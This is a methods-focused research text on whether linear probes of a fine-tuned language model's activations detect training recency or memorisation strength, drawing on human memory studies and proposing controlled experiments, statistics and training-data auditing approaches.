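Flexser and Bower's second question is useless for a binary probe. If the researcher swaps the labels and retrains a logistic-regression probe to detect "early", the best solution reverses the signs of the weights *w* and constant *b*, which turns the probability p into 1 − p. People favoured the repeated item under both questions, but the two probes can't, because they order every pair the same way.

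Two questions about different dates, such as "Which item appeared last?" and "Which item appeared first?", can have the same answer when one item has several exposures. If exposure times are random, a probe that reads only exposure count will score above chance on either question, favouring the more frequent item in both cases. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that the model stores the first and last dates separately. The two-date experiment avoids the problem because every alias has the same number of exposures.

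Reversing the question is more useful for a model's own reports, because its answers to the two questions need not be opposites. Suppose a model can compare two aliases that were last seen in the same stage, but one was seen many more times overall. The table shows which alias different rules would favour.

| Rule behind the answers | "Which is more recent?" | "Which is older?" |
|---|---|---|
| Compare strength | More exposures | Fewer exposures |
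| Guess from counts | More exposures | More exposures |
| Name the more familiar alias, whatever the question | More exposures | More exposures |
| Compare dates of last exposure | No preference | No preference |

The researcher can distinguish guessing from a general preference for familiar names by adding a question unrelated to training, such as which alias comes first alphabetically. If the model still tends to name the alias with more exposures, its answers about time are suspect too.

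Getting the model to answer at all is difficult. The model that reported training stages needed extra fine-tuning to do so. When every alias belongs to one stage, the correct answers to "more recent" and "older" are always opposites, so a model fine-tuned on both questions could learn to answer one and flip the result for the other, just like the probe. Training the model on one question and testing it on the other is more informative. Before using pairs with unequal counts, the researcher should check that the model answers both questions well when the counts are equal. Otherwise, its mistakes on the unequal pairs may come from misreading the new question.

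### Sorting by the judgment

Wrong answers can be more informative than the overall score. Jenkins and Ranganath (2016), in *Distinct neural mechanisms for remembering when an event occurred*, used them to look for signs of strength in the brain. They scanned 17 people over eight rounds. In each round, participants saw 39 photographs of objects, did arithmetic for 30 seconds, and then judged which of two objects shown six positions apart had appeared first. They were right with high confidence on 39% of pairs, right with low confidence on 26% and wrong on 33%. They rejected only 3% of pairs as containing a new object, so failure to recognise the objects explains few of the errors.

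The researchers went back to the brain activity from when people first saw each object, and sorted the objects by which one people later *judged* more recent. That was the newer object in correct pairs and the older one in wrong pairs. The comparison was

(older − newer in wrong pairs) − (older − newer in correct pairs).

It cancels any effect of the true order. Suppose activity is higher by *t* for whichever object came later, and by *j* for whichever object people judged later. In wrong pairs, the difference between older and newer is j − t. In correct pairs, the newer object has both advantages, so the difference is −t − j. Subtracting gives

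(j − t) − (−t − j) = 2j.

The effect of the true order cancels out, provided it is the same in both kinds of pair. Simply comparing newer objects with older ones would have mixed *t* with *j*, because most answers were correct.

The perirhinal cortex, which other studies link to the familiarity of objects, and part of the lateral prefrontal cortex were more active for objects that people later judged more recent. Jenkins and Ranganath took this as a sign that people judge recency by strength. People were also right more often when the patterns of hippocampal activity for the two objects had been less alike. That difference might reflect a gradually changing context that helps to date each object. Jenkins and Ranganath concluded that people use both kinds of information. The study was small, and the results for strength only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04 and 0.05).

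DuBrow and Davachi (2017), in a commentary also titled *Distinct neural mechanisms for remembering when an event occurred*, offered other explanations. One was that people might search backwards through memory from the present and stop at the first match. If they had barely registered the newer object, they could pass over it and stop at the older one. Brain activity would then have been higher when they first saw the older object, even though they never compared the strengths of the two memories.

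Response times fit this idea but don't establish it. *Response Latencies in Discriminations of Recency* (Muter, 1979) reports four experiments with lists of four or ten words. People took longer to choose the more recent word if it had appeared earlier in the list, while the position of the other word made little or no difference. Muter concluded that people process both words at once and answer as soon as they finish processing one. That process could be either a backward search or an assessment of both words' strengths that ends when one reaches a threshold.

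DuBrow and Davachi also suggested that people might work out the order by recalling the objects that came in between. In their earlier study, hippocampal patterns were more similar when people answered correctly, the opposite of what Jenkins and Ranganath found. They thought the difference might come from the study task, since theirs encouraged people to link the items together. They added that a study of activity at first viewing cannot show how people reach their answers later, and called for tests that compare explicit models of that process.

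A probe avoids most of these complications. It scores each alias separately, so it can't search past one alias to reach another or reconstruct what came between them. The researcher also records activations at the time of the test. But something like the backward search could occur when a model compares two aliases in one prompt, because the model might treat a poorly learned alias as unknown and choose the other by default. To test for this, the researcher can check whether the errors disappear when the model can recall facts about both aliases.

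### Are the misdated aliases the strongly memorised ones?

The same comparison works for a probe, with measured strength in place of brain activity. Suppose that in correctly ordered pairs the newer alias is on average 3 nats stronger, and in wrongly ordered pairs only 1 nat stronger. The result is

(−1) − (−3) = 2 nats,

so the probe's verdicts follow strength over and above the true order. A researcher who looked only at the wrong pairs would find the newer alias still ahead and might conclude that strength had nothing to do with the errors.

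A simpler version compares individual aliases within one training stage. If strength affects the probe, the stage 1 aliases it labels "late" should be unusually well memorised, and the stage 6 aliases it labels "early" should be unusually poorly memorised. Recency hardly varies within a stage, because every alias appears in the stage's final epoch, which lasted only about 83 steps in the six-stage run.

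This analysis needs no new training run. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which holds out every alias once. At 91% accuracy, that gives about 240 misdated aliases in each of the two stages. Using the probe's score, w·a + b, for every alias is better still, because the labels "early" and "late" don't show how close an alias was to the decision boundary.

We can also use the scores to test the strength-only account quantitatively. If scores in each stage follow a normal distribution with the same spread, 91% accuracy means that the averages for stages 1 and 6 are 2.68 standard deviations apart. Suppose aliases in stage 6 are on average 4 nats stronger than those in stage 1. If strength alone produces the gap and its effect is linear, each nat must raise the score by 0.67 standard deviations (2.68 / 4). The same slope should then appear among aliases *within* a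 stage.

Now suppose the measured slope within stages is only 0.2. Over 4 nats, strength accounts for 0.8 of the 2.68 standard deviations. The remaining 1.88 would let the probe separate aliases of equal strength with an accuracy of

Φ(1.88 / 2) = 83%.

Measurement error flattens the slope, so this calculation attributes too much to recency. If the strength measure has a reliability of 0.7 within a stage, the true slope is 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29 and the expected accuracy drops to 78%. The slope would also differ between stages if the effect of strength were curved, so the researcher should estimate it in all six stages before extrapolating from any of them.

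Even a steep slope doesn't prove that strength causes the errors. The researcher didn't assign the differences in strength within a stage, and some aliases may have quirks that make them both easier to memorise and more likely to look recent. To check, the researcher can train another model on the same aliases in different stages. If the second model's probe also dates the same aliases unusually late for their new stages, the quirk belongs to the aliases. If the errors instead change with measured strength, strength is the better explanation.

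The researcher still has to separate strength from exposure count. All counts were equal in the training-order study, so a slope within a stage cannot reflect the number of exposures. The opposite comparison requires aliases from the same stage with different counts but equal average strength, which Zhang and Emami's sharpened loss could produce. The researcher gives one random group of aliases eight exposures and another four, and increases the weight of the sharpened loss for the second group until both groups are equally strong on several measures. If the probe still labels the eight-exposure aliases "late" more often, its errors follow the number of exposures, or an effect of the training method that the strength measures miss. Repeating the comparison with the sharpened loss on both groups, at weights that keep them equally strong, would help to distinguish these explanations.

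## Separating elapsed training, interference and position in the run

Recency can mean the number of training steps since the last exposure to an item, the amount of competing material the model has learned since then, or the item's place in the sequence, counted from the start. A probe that still separates early aliases from late ones after the researcher has equated strength and exposure count could be detecting any of these. In the six-stage run, all three vary together. An alias from stage *k* has 6 − *k* later datasets competing with it and about 417 × (6 − *k*) later steps, so any one of these numbers determines the others.

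### Clock time or intervening items

In a list shown at a steady pace, the time since a word appeared and the number of later words also rise together. Hintzman separated them in two experiments published in 2004. The first analysed data from 20 people, who went through 550 nouns and judged how many items back each repeated noun had last appeared. A blank pause of 0.5 or 2.5 seconds followed each noun. The list alternated between fast blocks of 25 nouns, where 80% of the pauses were short, and slow blocks, where 80% were long. Mixing the pauses disguised the changes of pace. Nouns reappeared within a block at lags of 5, 11 or 20 items.

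If people judged recency by the number of intervening items, the pace should have made no difference. But judged lags were longer in the slow blocks, which lasted 55% longer on average. Plotted against time in seconds, the averages from both kinds of block fell on one curve,

judged lag = 3.56 × t^0.40,

which explained 99.6% of their variance. On this curve, 55% more time raises judged lag by 19%. The second experiment used first names and lags of 9 to 43, and gave almost the same curve.

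The second experiment also provides evidence against the idea that recognition and recency judgments depend on a single strength. At lag 9, people recognised more names in slow blocks, probably because the longer pauses gave them more time to learn each name. At lag 43, the difference tended to go the other way. Recency judgments showed no such crossover, and names in slow blocks seemed older. If both measures depended on a single strength, both should have shown the crossover.

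Maini, Labuzienski and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Impact of Time Lag and Item Lag in Relative Judgment*, found a similar pattern over a few seconds. They showed 29 people rapid lists of letters with random gaps, then asked which of two letters had come later. When the same number of letters followed the more recent of the two, each extra 0.18 seconds since it appeared added 0.044 seconds to the response time. When the elapsed time was the same, the number of later letters had no significant effect. However, a Bayesian test favoured no effect by a factor of only 1.7, so the number of letters may still matter a little. They also point out that a strength account is compatible with their result.

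Training has no equivalent of a blank pause, because a model's weights don't change between updates. Even an extra training step changes nothing if its gradient is zero and the optimiser has no momentum or weight decay (a small shrinkage of the weights at every step). Elapsed training can therefore affect activations only through updates. The experimental question is whether the number of updates, their total size or their content matters.

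### Distance from the present and place in a sequence

When people judge position rather than recency, they can use both ends of the list as landmarks, and the beginning seems especially useful. In a preliminary experiment in 1971, Hintzman and Block asked 35 people to judge where words had appeared in a 50-word list. Judged position rose most steeply over the first ten words. If people had relied on a fading memory strength, it would have risen least steeply there, because strength changes least among the oldest items. Hintzman and Block suggested that people might use contextual information, such as remembered thoughts or feelings, which could change fastest at the start of a new experience.

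Unlike people judging position, the training-order probe distinguished the newest stages better than the oldest. We would expect this if its signal depended on distance from the present, but also if it depended on memorisation strength that fades.

People can also remember a word's place within a list when they have forgotten which list it was in. In *Contextual Associations and Memory for Serial Position*, Hintzman, Block and Summers (1973) showed 52 people four lists of 20 words, then asked which list each word came from and whether it had been near the beginning or the end. When people wrongly assigned a word from the end of list 1 to list 2, they tended to place it near the end of list 2. If they had remembered only roughly when they saw the word, they should have placed it near the beginning of list 2, which is closest in time.

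The effect also appeared with three lists, but not reliably with two. In the three-list experiment, delaying the test to about 15 minutes after the last list made people less accurate about words from the end of that list, but did not reliably weaken their memory for position within a list. Hintzman and colleagues proposed that some parts of a person's mental context, such as the sense of how much they are trying to remember, reset with each list.

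Staged fine-tuning contains similar restarts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues reset the optimiser between stages, which cleared the gradient statistics it uses to scale updates. To test whether activations reflect position within a stage, a researcher can confine some aliases to the first half of a stage and others to the second half. A probe trained to distinguish the halves of stage 3 then scores aliases from stages 3 and 4. If it gives aliases from the second half of stage 3 a higher score for "late" than aliases from the first half of stage 4, which were trained more recently, it is detecting position within the stage.

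Sharp boundaries between datasets create another problem. In *Temporal Judgments and Contextual Change*, Block (1982) presented two lists of occupations either in the same room or in two very different rooms. Across three experiments, changing rooms helped people remember which list an occupation came from but did not affect their judgments of its position within the list. A feature shared by a whole list can therefore identify the list without indicating when it was presented.

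Aliases from the same training stage share the same updates, which might leave a common mark on their activations. A probe could use this mark to tell two stages apart, even on held-out aliases, without detecting their order. Arbitrary marks would not explain why six centroids line up in order, but they could raise a probe's accuracy on any pair of stages.

### Context matching and backward search

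One theory of how people judge distance from the present is context matching. An item brings back the mental context in which the person encountered it, and the more that context differs from the present one, the older the item seems. Howard, in *Scaling Behavior in the Temporal Context Model*, represents context as a vector that each new item changes slightly:

c_i = ρ × c_(i−1) + β × (input from item i).

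If the items are unrelated, the similarity between two contexts *n* items apart is ρⁿ. At ρ = 0.9, the similarity is 0.59 after five items and 0.12 after 20.

In this model, items drive the change in context, so judged recency should depend on the number of items. Hintzman's result fits only if context changes as quickly during a blank pause as during active work. The theory also predicts that restoring part of the old context will make an item seem more recent. Hintzman found a small effect like this in 2002, when people judged names more recent if they looked the same at test as when first shown. The closer match might also have produced a stronger memory signal.

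The formula ρⁿ has the same form as the fading strength in the toy rule, so the shape of a forgetting curve cannot distinguish the two. Restoring the old context is a better test. A researcher could mix one group of aliases with news articles and a later group with recipes, then briefly train the model on more news without any aliases. If the model relies on context matching, the older group should move towards the recent end, whereas the order should stay the same if it counts steps since exposure. The researcher would also have to measure strength, since the extra news might improve the model's memory for the older aliases.

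The rival theory, that people search backward through memory, fits Muter's finding that response times depended mainly on the position of the more recent word. In one of those experiments, some trials paired a word from the list with one that was not on it, and this did not slow people down.

A strength account can predict the same average times, so the fastest responses are more informative. If people search backwards through their memories, even their quickest answers should take longer for older items. If they compare each item with all their memories at once, the quickest answers should take about equally long at every lag, and lag should mainly affect the slow ones.

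Backward search can't explain the results of a probe that scores each alias separately. Context matching could have an equivalent in which the changing weights act as the context.

### Varying what the model learns afterwards

To find out which aspect of later training matters, a researcher can train a model on a group of aliases, save it, and continue training from that snapshot in several ways. In run A, the model trains on 51,200 samples about new aliases, in 400 batches of 128. Each of the other runs changes one aspect of this training.

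| Change from run A | If the number of steps matters | If the total size of updates matters | If competing material matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: the same samples in 800 batches of 64, at half the learning rate | Older | Same | Same |
| C: the same samples and batches, at half the learning rate | Same | More recent | More recent, because the model learns less |
| D: unrelated text, with the same number of steps and total size of updates | Same | Same | More recent |

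The entries show how old the original aliases should look compared with run A. Halving the learning rate in run B keeps the sum of the learning rates constant, but the weights may still move by a different amount, so the researcher should measure that movement and adjust the rate if necessary. The same applies to run D, because unrelated text may produce larger or smaller gradients.

These runs end in different models, so raw probe scores are not directly comparable. One solution is to finish every run by training a fresh group of aliases in the same way, and to use that group and some unseen aliases as reference points:

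relative score = (score − unseen score) / (fresh score − unseen score).

Zero then means that an alias looks unseen, and one that it looks newly learned.

Run D will probably also leave the original aliases better memorised, because unrelated text interferes less with them, and this would make a higher relative score ambiguous. If the original group includes aliases with different doses, the researcher can compare aliases that are equally well memorised in runs A and D, although their exposure counts will differ.

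### The same alias at several checkpoints

In a finished model, an alias with an earlier last exposure is always less recent, so position in the run and recency can't be separated. Saved checkpoints make it possible to vary one while holding the other fixed. If the model last trained on an alias at step 1,000, that exposure is 500 steps old at step 1,500 and 2,000 steps old at step 3,000, but its position stays the same. Two aliases at different positions can also be equally recent, as when one last trained on at step 1,000 is tested at step 1,500 and another last trained on at step 2,000 is tested at step 2,500.

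Let *p* be the step of the last exposure and *c* the checkpoint. The researcher applies one fixed probe at every checkpoint and fits its average score to

score = a + b × p + g × c.

The probe score can be modelled as a linear function of p, the training step at which the model saw an item, and c, the checkpoint's training step, with coefficients b and g respectively. If only position matters, g is zero. If only recency matters, the score depends on c − p, so g = −b. Retraining the probe at each checkpoint could hide the changes the researcher wants to measure, because the probe could adapt to them.

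Later training may also shift the activations of every alias, including unseen ones, which would affect g. Subtracting the average score of unseen aliases at each checkpoint corrects for this, provided the shift is the same for trained and unseen aliases. Adding recency as a third variable can't correct for it, because recency is always c − p.

In the snapshots that Krasheninnikov and colleagues took after each training stage, each dataset moved back along the main axis as later stages followed. The axis therefore does not encode a fixed position in the sequence, although another direction might. Memorisation strength probably faded over the same checkpoints, so the snapshots do not separate it from recency.

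### Cyclic training

Repeating items in a fixed order can make an older item stronger than a newer one without giving it more exposures. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia-1B on 100 news articles, with ten gradient steps on each, and went through the same sequence five times. During the second pass, the loss on the first article rose until about the 60th article and then began to fall. By the time the model returned to the first article, it had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. When the other articles were reshuffled for each pass, the loss kept rising until the model trained on the first article again.

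The recovery was stronger in larger models and appeared with sequences of 10 to 200 articles. Dividing the same total update into more steps also strengthened it, which is a reason to test the number of steps separately, as in run B.

The effect allows a test at the end of a pass, when the model has seen every article the same number of times. The first article is then the least recent, but the model should remember it better than an article from around position 40. A recency signal should place the first article before the 40th, while a strength signal should reverse that order. The researcher should repeat the experiment with different article orders and check the loss on each article, so that differences between the articles don't decide the result.

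A reversed order would not prove that the probe detects strength, because cyclic training also gives the weights a repeating structure. Yang and colleagues found that the last layer's weights traced a helix, moving closer to an earlier state as the same article was about to come up again. This resembles the return of an old context, so context matching could also make the first article look recent. If the probe keeps the first article at the old end, both explanations become less likely.

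Cyclic recovery might explain the reversals after re-exposure in the training-order study, but the match is imperfect. Yang and colleagues found that training on an article helped the article before it almost as much as the one after it. Re-exposure to stage 4 should therefore affect stage 3 as well as stage 5, whereas Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the effect only for later datasets. Their model had also not gone through the six stages repeatedly.

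### A continuous stream of items

Hintzman's long lists suggest a way to avoid stage boundaries. They had 550 items and no breaks, so the beginning soon became too distant to be a useful landmark. Hintzman also excluded the first 50 trials as practice.

When training a model, the researcher can give each alias its 20 exposures within its own 400-step window and stagger the windows, so that at any moment some aliases are entering training and others are leaving it. The learning rate stays constant and the optimiser is never reset. Training begins with several hundred steps on filler aliases, because the earliest updates may be unusual while the model learns the format of the questions. It also ends with filler, so that the last test aliases face later competition as the others do.

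The researcher can also use the stream to test a probe on a part of the model's training that the probe was not trained on. For example, the probe can be trained on aliases last seen between steps 500 and 1,000 or between steps 1,500 and 2,000, then tested on ordering those last seen between steps 1,000 and 1,500. It should succeed if it detects a graded signal, but not if it has learned only the distinctive marks of particular stretches.

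*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable measure for this, although it concerns the order of text within a prompt rather than in training. It fits a direction to representations of random words, then tests whether that fixed direction puts segments from five other datasets in the right order. The score is Kendall's τ, which, when there are no ties, is the proportion of pairs in the correct order minus the proportion in the wrong order. It is zero on average for random ordering and negative when the order tends to reverse. Applying the same test to a second stream with new aliases and a different order of filler would show whether the direction generalises beyond one training run.

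## Combining the designs in one experiment

A small team can run most of these tests on one set of fine-tuned models. The protocol below uses Llama-3.2-1B and 16,000 aliases, as the training-order study did, so the team can check that the simplest comparison reproduces a published result before relying on the new comparisons.

### Conditions, exposures and measures

In each run, the researcher assigns the aliases at random to four groups.

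| Group | Aliases | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe training | 4,800 | 8 passes in one stage, standard loss | Train the recency probe |
| Grid | 7,200 | 2, 4, 8 or 16 passes in one stage, with standard or sharpened loss | Test the probe |
| Two dates | 3,600 | 4 passes in one of stages 1 to 3 and 4 in one of stages 4 to 6 | Train and test one probe for each date |
| Untrained | 400 | None | Baseline for scores and strength |

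Each alias has four training samples, so 2 to 16 passes give it 8 to 64 exposures. The grid has 48 cells (six stages × four doses × two losses), with 150 aliases in each. Every alias appears in the last pass of its stage, so a larger dose does not make its last exposure more recent. Its other passes are chosen at random from the earlier ones.

Zhang and Emami used the same sharpened loss to raise memorisation without adding exposures. It can multiply the gradient by ten at their setting, so the researcher should begin with a small weight. The learning rate stays constant, and the optimiser keeps its state between stages. With 128 samples per batch, a stage takes about 630 steps and six runs take about 23,000 steps, roughly nine times as many as the published six-stage run.

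The researcher uses a pilot run, left out of the results, to set the doses and the weight of the sharpened loss, to pick one layer and token for the probe, and to find cells with equal average strength. For example, if strength halves every two stages, 16 passes in stage 2, 8 in stage 4 and 4 in stage 6 should end up with equal strength.

The researcher saves the model before training and after every stage. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* used checkpoints saved during training to show that documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end. The final model alone did not reveal this loss.

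The main measure of strength is the log-odds of the trained answer against other plausible answers, averaged over all four facts about an alias and two wordings of each question. It includes every fact because Wei and colleagues found that models memorise some attributes, such as occupation, differently from others. Extraction serves as a check, as does relearning speed for a few aliases per cell.

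The recency probe is a linear regression that predicts the stage number from the activation. The researcher trains a new one for each run, on the probe-training group only, and freezes its weights before scoring the grid. The researcher trains the two-date probes on three-quarters of the two-date aliases and scores them on the rest.

### Rotating the datasets

The probe-training and grid aliases belong to six datasets, A to F, of 2,000 aliases each. In a single run, each dataset appears at only one stage, so any peculiarity of dataset A could be mistaken for an effect of its stage. The researcher therefore moves the datasets through the stages over six runs.

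| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Stage 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1** | A | B | F | C | E | D |
| **Run 2** | B | C | A | D | F | E |
| **Run 3** | C | D | B | E | A | F |
| **Run 4** | D | E | C | F | B | A |
| **Run 5** | E | F | D | A | C | B |
| **Run 6** | F | A | E | B | D | C |

Across the runs, each dataset occupies every stage once and directly follows every other dataset once. Shifting the order by one stage per run would not achieve the second property. The researcher keeps the datasets fixed but redraws the doses, losses and two-date assignments for each run.

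Hintzman and Block took the same precaution with people. Between sessions, they rotated the words through nine conditions and the conditions through positions in each part of the list, so that no result depended on a particular word.

Rotation also gives each alias up to six dates, so the researcher can pick out any alias that the probe classifies as late in every run.

### The run is the unit of replication

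Six runs give 43,200 scores from the grid, but the scores are not all independent, because all the aliases in a run share the same sequence of updates and anything unusual about that sequence affects them all. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a million network packets simulated in a single run, which are one experimental unit observed a million times. Treating them as a million replications is called pseudoreplication.

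Some invented numbers show the size of the error. Suppose scores within a stage have a standard deviation of 1, and the true gap between two stages varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.15. A researcher who compares 1,000 aliases from each stage of one run, and treats them as independent, calculates a standard error of

√(2 / 1,000) = 0.045.

As an estimate of the average gap over many runs, the result is much less certain:

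√(0.045² + 0.15²) = 0.157.

Even a million aliases per stage would reduce the standard error only to 0.15, while six runs reduce it to 0.064. With six values, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.57 standard errors either way, or ±0.16. Pooling all the aliases from the six runs as if they were independent would give ±0.04, an interval less than a quarter as wide.

The remedy is to calculate each result separately for every run and then analyse the six values. With only six runs, all would agree in direction with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, even if a signal had no effect, so a single disagreement leaves a simple sign test inconclusive. Krishnamachari recommends at least ten seeds, and two full rotations would exceed that.

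More runs can't show that the result holds for other models, because every run starts from the same pretrained weights. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) describes a statistical method that accounts for variation between training seeds as well as test examples, but it needs models trained with different seeds. A team that can't pretrain its own models should at least repeat one rotation on another model, such as Qwen2.5.

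### The joint regression

The main analysis relates the probe's score to all three quantities at once:

score = run effect + b₁ × lag + b₂ × strength + b₃ × log₂(exposures) + error.

Lag is the number of stages since the alias's last exposure. The run effect lets each run have its own average score, but the influence of lag may also differ between runs. The simplest solution is to fit the equation separately to each run's 48 cell averages, then calculate a confidence interval for each coefficient from its six values.

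The sharpened loss is essential to this regression because it changes strength while lag and exposures stay the same. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each stage of lag lowers strength by 0.5 nats, each doubling of exposures raises it by 1, and the sharpened loss adds 1. Without the sharpened loss, strength would be an exact combination of lag and exposures. A score that rose by 1 for every nat of strength would then be identical to one that fell by 0.5 per stage and rose by 1 per doubling, and no amount of data would let us distinguish them.

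**The trap.** Lag itself lowers strength. Adjusting for strength therefore removes the part of the recency effect that works through forgetting, and b₁ estimates only what remains. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives the general rule, that controlling for a variable through which a cause acts leaves only the cause's direct effect. To estimate the total effect, the researcher fits the equation again without strength:

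total effect of lag = b₁ + (effect of lag on strength) × b₂.

If the total is −0.5 per stage and b₁ is zero, older aliases get lower scores only because the model has partly forgotten them. Lag still affects the probe through this forgetting, so reporting no effect would be wrong.

Adjusting for strength can also distort b₁. At eight passes, a stage 2 alias that is as strong as the average stage 6 alias must be unusually easy to memorise. If easy aliases also look more recent for some other reason, comparing aliases of equal strength will hide part of the recency effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the same problem in medicine, where a treatment that saves weak patients leaves more of them among the survivors, so treated and untreated survivors are not comparable.

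Cell averages largely avoid this distortion, because random assignment gives every cell a typical mix of easy and hard aliases. The analysis still assumes that the sharpened loss affects the score only through strength. It also assumes linear effects, so the researcher should check whether adding a squared strength term changes b₁.

### Three invented outcomes

The numbers in this comparison are all invented. They keep the assumptions about strength from the regression example, and scores within a cell have a standard deviation of 1. In every case, the total effect of lag is −0.5 per stage:

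- **Strength signal.** The score rises by 1 per nat of strength and does not otherwise depend on lag.
- **Separate recency signal.** The score falls by 0.5 per stage and does not depend on strength.
- **Mixture.** The score falls by 0.25 per stage and rises by 0.5 per nat.

If the average scores of two cells differ by D, a random pair falls in the same order as the averages with probability Φ(D / √2). For example, 16 passes in stage 2 and 4 passes in stage 6 leave equal strength. The mixture then gives the newer alias an advantage of 4 × 0.25 = 1, and the probe orders 76% of pairs correctly.

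| Test | Strength | Recency | Mixture | What could remain undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages 2 and 6, 8 passes each: newer alias scored later | 92% | 92% | 92% | All three predict a high score |
| Equal strength, 16 passes in stage 2 and 4 in stage 6: newer scored later | 50% | 92% | 76% | At 50%, a count signal may be cancelling recency |
| Conflict, 16 passes in stage 2 and 2 in stage 6: newer scored later | 24% | 92% | 64% | At 50%, the signals may cancel or the probe may fail at these doses |
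| Same stage, 16 passes and 2: 16-pass alias scored later | 98% | 50% | 86% | A high score may reflect strength or exposure count |
| Same stage and passes: sharpened-loss alias scored later | 76% | 50% | 64% | At 50%, the sharpened loss may have failed to raise strength |
| Same stage and strength, 8 standard passes and 4 sharpened: 8-pass alias scored later | 50% | 50% | 50% | Another result may reflect exposure count or the loss itself |
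| Two dates: products of the probes' effects | Equal, both dates matter | Equal, only the last date matters | Unequal | Unequal products may come from two strengths that fade at different rates |
| Change in score per nat among aliases in one cell | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | A slope may come from quirks of the aliases |
| The same alias at later checkpoints | Looks older | Looks older | Looks older | Only a fixed position in the run predicts no change |
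| Lag coefficient without strength | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | All three predict the same value |
| Lag coefficient with strength | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 | The interval may include both 0 and −0.5 |

The sharpened loss also helps detect a probe that reads recency and exposure count but not strength, which most of the other pair tests would miss. Suppose the probe's score falls by 0.5 per stage and rises by 1 per doubling of exposures. Its results in the first four rows are exactly the same as the strength signal's. But it scores sharpened and standard aliases alike when they have the same number of passes, and it classifies the eight-pass alias as later in 76% of the pairs with equal strength and unequal counts.

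The team has to use run-level results to decide between the outcomes. Suppose the accuracies on equal-strength pairs in six runs are 71%, 79%, 74%, 82%, 70% and 80%. The mean is 76%, with a 95% interval from 71% to 81%. This interval excludes 50% and 92%, which favours the mixture. If the interval ran from 45% to 80%, the test would not distinguish a strength signal from a mixture, and the team would need more runs.

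If accuracy at equal strength is close to 50%, the researcher should train another probe on half the aliases in the equal-strength cells and test it on the other half before concluding that the activations contain no separate record. If accuracy is well above 50% and exposure count does not explain it, the researcher can use the branched runs that vary later training to test whether the signal follows steps or competing material.

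### Common failures

If the model forgets quickly, the strength ranges of different stages may not overlap, so that even 16 passes in stage 2 leave an alias weaker than two passes in stage 6. The intended conflict pairs then contain no conflict, because the newer alias is also the stronger one. A plot of strength by stage shows this problem. In the regression, the interval for b₁ is very wide, or the estimate changes sharply when the researcher drops one cell. A wider range of doses or shorter stages should help.

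**Ceiling memorisation.** After enough passes, the model answers nearly every question correctly, so aliases with 8 and 16 passes have the same accuracy even if one group is more firmly retained. This shows up as a strength measure that stops rising with dose while relearning speed or the probe's score continues to change. Accuracy saturated on some of Wei and colleagues' test sets, but the loss remained informative because it reflected the margin of the correct predictions. If the log-odds also level off, the researcher should reduce all the doses.

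A probe refitted on the conflict cells can do well without any information about time. The newer alias in these cells is always the weaker one, so the probe can learn that weak means late. With the invented strength signal, such a probe would order 76% of held-out conflict pairs correctly, but only 8% of ordinary pairs with equal exposures. The additional probe must therefore train on cells of equal strength.

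Choosing the best layer and token on test data inflates the probe's accuracy. Sixteen layers and ten tokens give 160 possible probes. On 150 pairs, a guessing probe's accuracy has a standard deviation of about four percentage points, so the best of 160 independent guessing probes would score about 61%. The inflation is smaller for real probes because those from neighbouring layers are similar. The usual signs are that accuracy falls when the researcher uses the same layer and token on a new run, or that probes with shuffled labels also score above 50% after the same selection. Choosing the layer and token in the pilot prevents this.

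### What an auditor can check without the training history

An auditor examining someone else's model usually can't assign doses or dates, so how much the auditor can establish depends on what the developer provides.

Intermediate checkpoints are the most useful, because they can date an exposure without a probe. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, the average effect of a document on the model's probabilities stayed near zero until the model trained on it, then jumped and gradually faded. The researchers saw this clearly by comparing the model with a twin that had never trained on the inserted documents. An auditor without a twin can look for a jump in the model's probabilities for a group of suspect texts but not for similar texts it never saw.

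A developer may also disclose part of the training order, such as the order of the Wikipedia documents, as Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest. If the developer shuffled the data, the auditor can correlate that order with the probabilities the model assigns to the texts, then compare the result with those for random reorderings. The test can expose a false account of a model's training. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence that one widely studied Pythia model, documented as trained on deduplicated data, had actually trained on the version with duplicates. But the test uses the strength of memorisation as a sign of order, so it can't show that the model stores dates.

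Often the auditor has only the fine-tuned model and the public model it started from. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the original model as a reference in this situation. In the OLMo 2 experiment, a comparison with the published starting checkpoint needed about 87 matched pairs of documents to have an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been in the training data, while a comparison with the exact twin needed only 13.

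Matching the documents is crucial. Training on some arXiv papers raised the probability of other arXiv papers more than a single exposure to a paper raised its own probability. When the researchers compared 13 papers the model had never seen with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

None of these comparisons of a final model can separate when the model saw a single text from how many times it saw it. The effect in OLMo 2 grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32, and fell to 39% of its peak after 4,000 to 6,000 further updates. Two or three older copies could therefore leave about the same effect as one new copy.

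Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning might help to recover pretraining order. An auditor who can fine-tune a copy of the model could also follow this up by training new aliases with known doses and lags, then finding which combinations match an existing fact's probe score and measured strength.

Under the invented strength signal, both measurements carry the same information, so many combinations of lag and dose would fit. Under the mixture, they give two different equations for lag and dose, which in principle have one solution. But the direct effect of lag is only 0.25 per stage and the scatter between aliases is 1, so the estimate for a single fact could be off by several stages. The auditor would have to average over a group of facts that probably share a history, and assume that facts from pretraining behave like newly trained aliases.
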